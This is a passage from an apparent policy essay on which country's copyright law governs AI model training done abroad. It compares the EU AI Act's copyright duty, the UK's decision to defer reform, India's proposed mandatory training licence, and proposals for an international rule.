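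The rule also treats companies unequally. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that large developers can use other countries' exceptions more easily than small ones can. Many British start-ups fine-tune models that others trained abroad, which means training them further on specialist data. They are less able to do this in another country. A strict copyright law may therefore bind the start-up but not the American company that supplied its model.

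That is a good argument for treating the two alike, but a government could do so by relaxing its own law, as some developers want, instead of extending it abroad.

### The case for letting location decide

Suppose that a newspaper puts an article online for anyone to read, but uses its robots.txt file to tell AI crawlers to stay away. A company wants to train a commercial model on the article without a licence. The answer varies from country to country, according to the UK government's survey of foreign laws and, for India, AZB & Partners:

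| Law | May the company train on the article? |
|---|---|
| EU | No, if the file counts as a valid opt-out from the data mining exception |
| UK | No. The data mining exception covers only non-commercial research |
| Japan | Probably not. Official guidance excludes material that such files restrict |
| Singapore | Yes, if the company has lawful access to the article |
| United States | Depends on fair use, which the courts are still working out |
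| India | Uncertain. The July 2026 ruling favoured OpenAI partly because ANI had not blocked its crawlers |

If all six laws applied to a training run in Virginia, the company would have to follow the strictest of them. It could not easily remove the article for British users alone, because everyone uses the same weights. It would have to train a second model, withdraw from the UK, or apply the British rule worldwide. A country with a small share of the company's customers could in effect decide what the company may train on anywhere, and so could a single court by issuing an injunction.

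Rättzén warns that developers would face "multiple, conflicting copyright laws". Most of these laws don't strictly conflict, since none requires anyone to train on the article. A company that follows the strictest rule also complies with the others, so the burden is the cost of compliance. Remedies are more likely to conflict. In Delhi, ANI wanted OpenAI to delete ANI's works, while OpenAI said that American law required it to keep the data. Courts in several countries might also award damages for the same copy in Virginia.

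The strongest argument for the location rule is that it respects each country's right to make its own choices about copyright. The copyright treaties let countries create exceptions that pass a three-step test: an exception must be confined to special cases, not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work, and not unreasonably harm the owner's interests. Singapore has used that freedom to allow commercial data analysis. If British law also governed training in Singapore, the exception would be of little use to any developer with British customers.

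But the UK can make the same complaint. It has chosen not to allow commercial training without a licence, and that choice has little effect if most of the models sold to British customers come from places that do allow it. It seems right that the location rule gives Singapore control over copying on servers there, since that is where the act occurs. The UK also has an interest in what companies sell to its public, and the rule does not stop it from setting conditions for the sale.

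### Does copyright law influence where companies train?

There is little evidence that developers move their training to escape copyright. Rättzén, writing in 2024, had not yet seen any do so. He quotes OpenAI's warning to the US Patent and Trademark Office that copyright barriers could "drive innovation to a foreign jurisdiction with relaxed copyright constraints". OpenAI was arguing for lenient rules, so its warning is weak evidence of what it would do.

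The UK government expects lenient copyright law to attract developers, but it also lists computing resources, energy costs, support for start-ups and other regulation as reasons for choosing a location. It calls its evidence on how copyright affects AI development "limited and uncertain". According to EM Law (2026), the government's impact assessment suggests that existing copyright law could remain a significant constraint on training competitive general-purpose models in the UK, but this forecast doesn't show that any particular company left.

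Large AI companies told the government that they usually train in the United States. They may be seeking lenient law, but many of them are American and would probably train there anyway. The United States is also not an especially safe choice, since more than 70 copyright cases involving AI had reportedly begun there by March 2026, and most of them depended on fair use. A developer that cared only about copyright would do better to train in Singapore, but the government says many large models are trained in the United States and China.

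Stability AI may have chosen American data centres to avoid UK copyright law, or because it could rent enough chips there. The government also mentions firms that had paid to license British datasets and trained on them abroad. Those firms presumably went abroad for some reason other than avoiding copyright law.

Copyright law may still affect a company's choice between two otherwise similar locations, and it could matter more if other American courts follow the Third Circuit in rejecting fair use. For now, the fear of a mass move to lenient countries is mostly speculation. The complaint that authors cannot enforce their rights at home doesn't depend on such a move, because they face that difficulty whatever the company's reasons for training abroad.

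### The EU's duty on companies that sell models

Under the EU's AI Act, selling a model in the EU triggers a copyright duty. Article 53(1)(c) requires providers of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for identifying and respecting opt-outs from the data mining exception. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality* explains that Article 53(1)(d) also requires them to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of their training content.

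Recital 106, part of the EU AI Act's explanatory preamble, applies the duty to have a copyright policy "regardless of the jurisdiction in which the copyright-relevant acts" behind the training take place, according to the European Commission's *Recital 106* page. The law firm Freshfields thinks legislators wanted to prevent a "race to the bottom".

In the newspaper example, a developer that ignored robots.txt in Virginia would not have infringed German copyright there, and an American court might excuse the copying as fair use. But selling the model in Germany could breach the AI Act. The European Commission could fine the developer, although the Act gives the newspaper no claim for damages. The duty therefore helps owners who want to keep their works out of training more than those who want compensation for past copying.

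Lawyers disagree about whether the duty extends to foreign training. *All AIs on the EU* (2025) points out that recitals help courts interpret a regulation but are not binding, and that Article 53 itself does not mention any effect outside the EU. Article 53 also requires a policy to comply with EU copyright law, which is territorial. A company could therefore argue that it complies by doing all its copying in Virginia, where EU copyright law does not apply.

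The reply is that Article 53 also mentions opt-outs specifically, and a crawler in Virginia can read and follow an opt-out as easily as one in Munich. The duty also falls on everyone who sells a general-purpose model in the EU, and it would achieve little if it did not cover models trained outside the EU. On this view, the recital helps a court choose between two possible readings of the article and does not add an obligation. This argument seems persuasive for opt-outs, but less so for the rest of EU copyright law.

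The EU Court of Justice has not settled whether the place of training should decide which copyright law applies. *Like Company v Google*, which is still undecided, is the first generative AI case to reach the court, according to *CJEU Advocate General Outlines Copyright Limits for AI News Summaries* (McDermott, 2026). Milejska (2026), in *Copyright law in European Union law and artificial intelligence*, finds that the conflict between the EU's global ambitions and territorial copyright leaves developers outside the EU uncertain about their position.

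In MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025), copyright scholar João Pedro Quintais suggested that legislators could delete Recital 106 when they next simplify the AI Act, or that the Commission could clarify it in non-binding guidance. The article also reports that the drafters of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI removed references to the recital from earlier versions, which avoided a dispute over it but left the question unresolved for companies.

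The Commission's powers to enforce the duty took effect on 2 August 2026. In May, negotiators had kept that date in a provisional deal to change the AI Act, according to IP and Legal Filings' *The EU Digital Omnibus Agreement and AI Act Article 53*.

Further reform is possible, though none of the steps taken so far has changed the law. The European Parliament called for new rules in March (Euronews, *EU Parliament urges new rules to protect creative works from AI training*, 2026). The Commission then ran a consultation that covered AI and copyright and closed on 3 November (The Brussels Times, *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation*, 2026). Two weeks later, Germany and ten other member states pressed for new rules (Euronews, *Germany and 10 other EU countries urge new copyright rules*, 2026).

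Another option is to regulate what the model produces for users. Rättzén considers this as a way to avoid interfering with other countries' laws. Advocate General Szpunar has advised that the EU would not breach territoriality by applying its special right for press publishers when a chatbot uses their articles in its answers. But a rule about answers does not help an author whose work the developer used only for training.

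### The UK's decision to wait

Parliament required the UK government to consider models trained overseas, as Mishcon de Reya's *Copyright and AI* notes. The government had already asked about them in a consultation that drew 11,520 responses. Of the respondents who stated a preference, 81% wanted stronger copyright with licences required in all cases, and 3% chose the government's original proposal, a data mining exception with an opt-out.

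Copyright owners disagreed on how to deal with foreign training. Some thought the existing law on importing infringing copies was enough. The Publishers' Association argued that if a developer trained abroad on works protected in the UK, "making that model available in the UK amounts to copyright infringement". Others asked Parliament to make foreign-trained models comply with UK copyright law before companies could offer them in the UK. Many preferred a regulatory duty like the EU's. Technology groups warned that such measures could reduce the supply of models.

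On 18 March 2026 the UK government announced that it would not "at this time" amend copyright law for models trained abroad. It thought that if it did, some providers might buy licences, but others might delay new models, restrict their features or leave the British market. That would also hurt British start-ups that build on foreign models. The risks are plausible, but the government called the effects uncertain, and a company with many paying customers in the UK would have a strong reason to stay.

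The government wanted the courts to consider the question first, and pointed to the appeal in *Getty Images v Stability AI*. This is a weak reason to wait, because the appeal concerns only the import rules, which do not cover hosted services such as ChatGPT. Most of the policy problem will remain whichever side wins.

A House of Lords committee recommended an approach based on licensing but said it would be hard to enforce against models trained abroad. Mondaq's *House of Lords committee endorses licensing first approach to AI and copyright* warns that unless the government addresses this problem, the approach will mainly bind companies that choose to comply. The government is not planning a new regulator for AI and copyright, according to Wiggin's *AI and Copyright*, so an EU-style duty would need someone to enforce it.

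The position had changed little by the autumn. On 27 August, in response to Edward Phelan's petition *Protect creators' rights*, the government repeated that it would change copyright law only if it was confident the changes were workable. It was still reviewing how creators can control the use of their works online. In a letter of 13 October, published as the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), the chair of the Commons culture committee, Caroline Dinenage, asked which minister was now responsible for AI and copyright and when that review would appear.

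### India's proposed licence

India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade has proposed making developers pay for training. Its December 2025 working paper, *One Nation One License One Payment*, recommends a mandatory blanket licence covering all copyright works to which a developer has lawful access. Under the scheme, as the UK government summarises it:

1. Developers could train on these works without asking each owner.
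2. They would have to pay royalties to a central body.
3. That body would pass the money to collecting societies, which would distribute it to copyright owners.

ANI would be paid, but it could no longer refuse permission or hold out for its own price.

The UK government and AZB & Partners both describe the proposal, but neither explains how it would apply to training abroad. The answer depends partly on OpenAI's challenge in Delhi. A copyright licence permits something that copyright law restricts, so if the Indian Act does not restrict copying in Virginia, OpenAI needs no Indian licence for it. A scheme built on the present Act would then charge a start-up that trains in Bengaluru but not an American competitor that trains abroad, which is the opposite of what most legislators would want.

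If the division bench instead adopted Justice Bansal's view of the chain of copying, the licence could cover the American copies. But his fair dealing ruling means Parliament would probably also have to narrow section 52, because a developer does not need a licence for copying that the section already permits.

India's Parliament could avoid both problems by requiring payment from any company that sells a generative AI service in India, wherever it trained the model. This would work more like a levy on sales than a traditional copyright licence. Deciding how much of a model's revenue to attribute to Indian works would still be difficult, and the UK government regards statutory licensing for foreign-trained models as untested.

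A royalty in India would also fit awkwardly with the EU's opt-outs. The Indian licence would let a developer train on an article even if the newspaper objected. If the developer also wanted to sell the model in the EU, it might have to leave that article out of the training data. It could comply with both laws but would get less for its royalty.

The proposal is not law. The consultation ended on 6 February 2026, and AZB & Partners wrote in August that Parliament had not passed any amendment, so the Delhi court's interim findings still applied.

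### Attempts at an international rule

As more countries regulate the sale of foreign-trained models, companies could face many of the same burdens as if each country's copyright law applied to the training. Rättzén reports that Brazil intends to follow the EU, and compares the trend with data privacy, where several countries adopted rules that apply to foreign companies. Rules on sales are still easier to justify, because a company can avoid them by leaving the market and because they do not treat training abroad as if it had happened locally.

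Rättzén suggests borrowing from patent law, which can protect a method of making something, such as a chemical process. If a factory abroad uses a patented method, the patent owner cannot treat the manufacture as infringement at home, but can object when somebody imports the product. International treaties settled how far this protection goes. A similar copyright rule could restrict the sale of a model whose training would have infringed if done in the importing country. Rättzén thinks this may require changes to the copyright treaties. The rule would also need to cover hosted services, or it would have the same gap as the UK's import rules.

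The International Association for the Protection of Intellectual Property (AIPPI), a private body, has proposed something similar. According to Denuo, a law firm, an earlier AIPPI resolution recommends treating an AI system as an infringing article if more than a trivial part of its training used copyright material unlawfully, or if it was developed specifically to produce infringing outputs. The first test is much broader than the one the High Court applied to Stable Diffusion, because it does not require the model to contain a copy. But a court would still have to decide which country's law determines whether the training was unlawful.

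AIPPI took up that sort of question in *Online infringement and territoriality considerations* (2026), study guidelines that aim to propose common rules on jurisdiction and applicable law for online copyright disputes, and an agreed interpretation of Article 5(2) of the Berne Convention. TLBlog reported that AIPPI hoped to adopt a resolution at its October congress. AIPPI's *News & Reports* page announces the leadership that took office after the congress in Hamburg but lists no resolution on this subject.

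Even if AIPPI has agreed on a text, the text cannot bind any court. Governments would have to adopt the rules. According to TLBlog, they disagreed sharply about jurisdiction over intellectual property in earlier negotiations at the Hague Conference, an intergovernmental body that drafts treaties on cross-border disputes.
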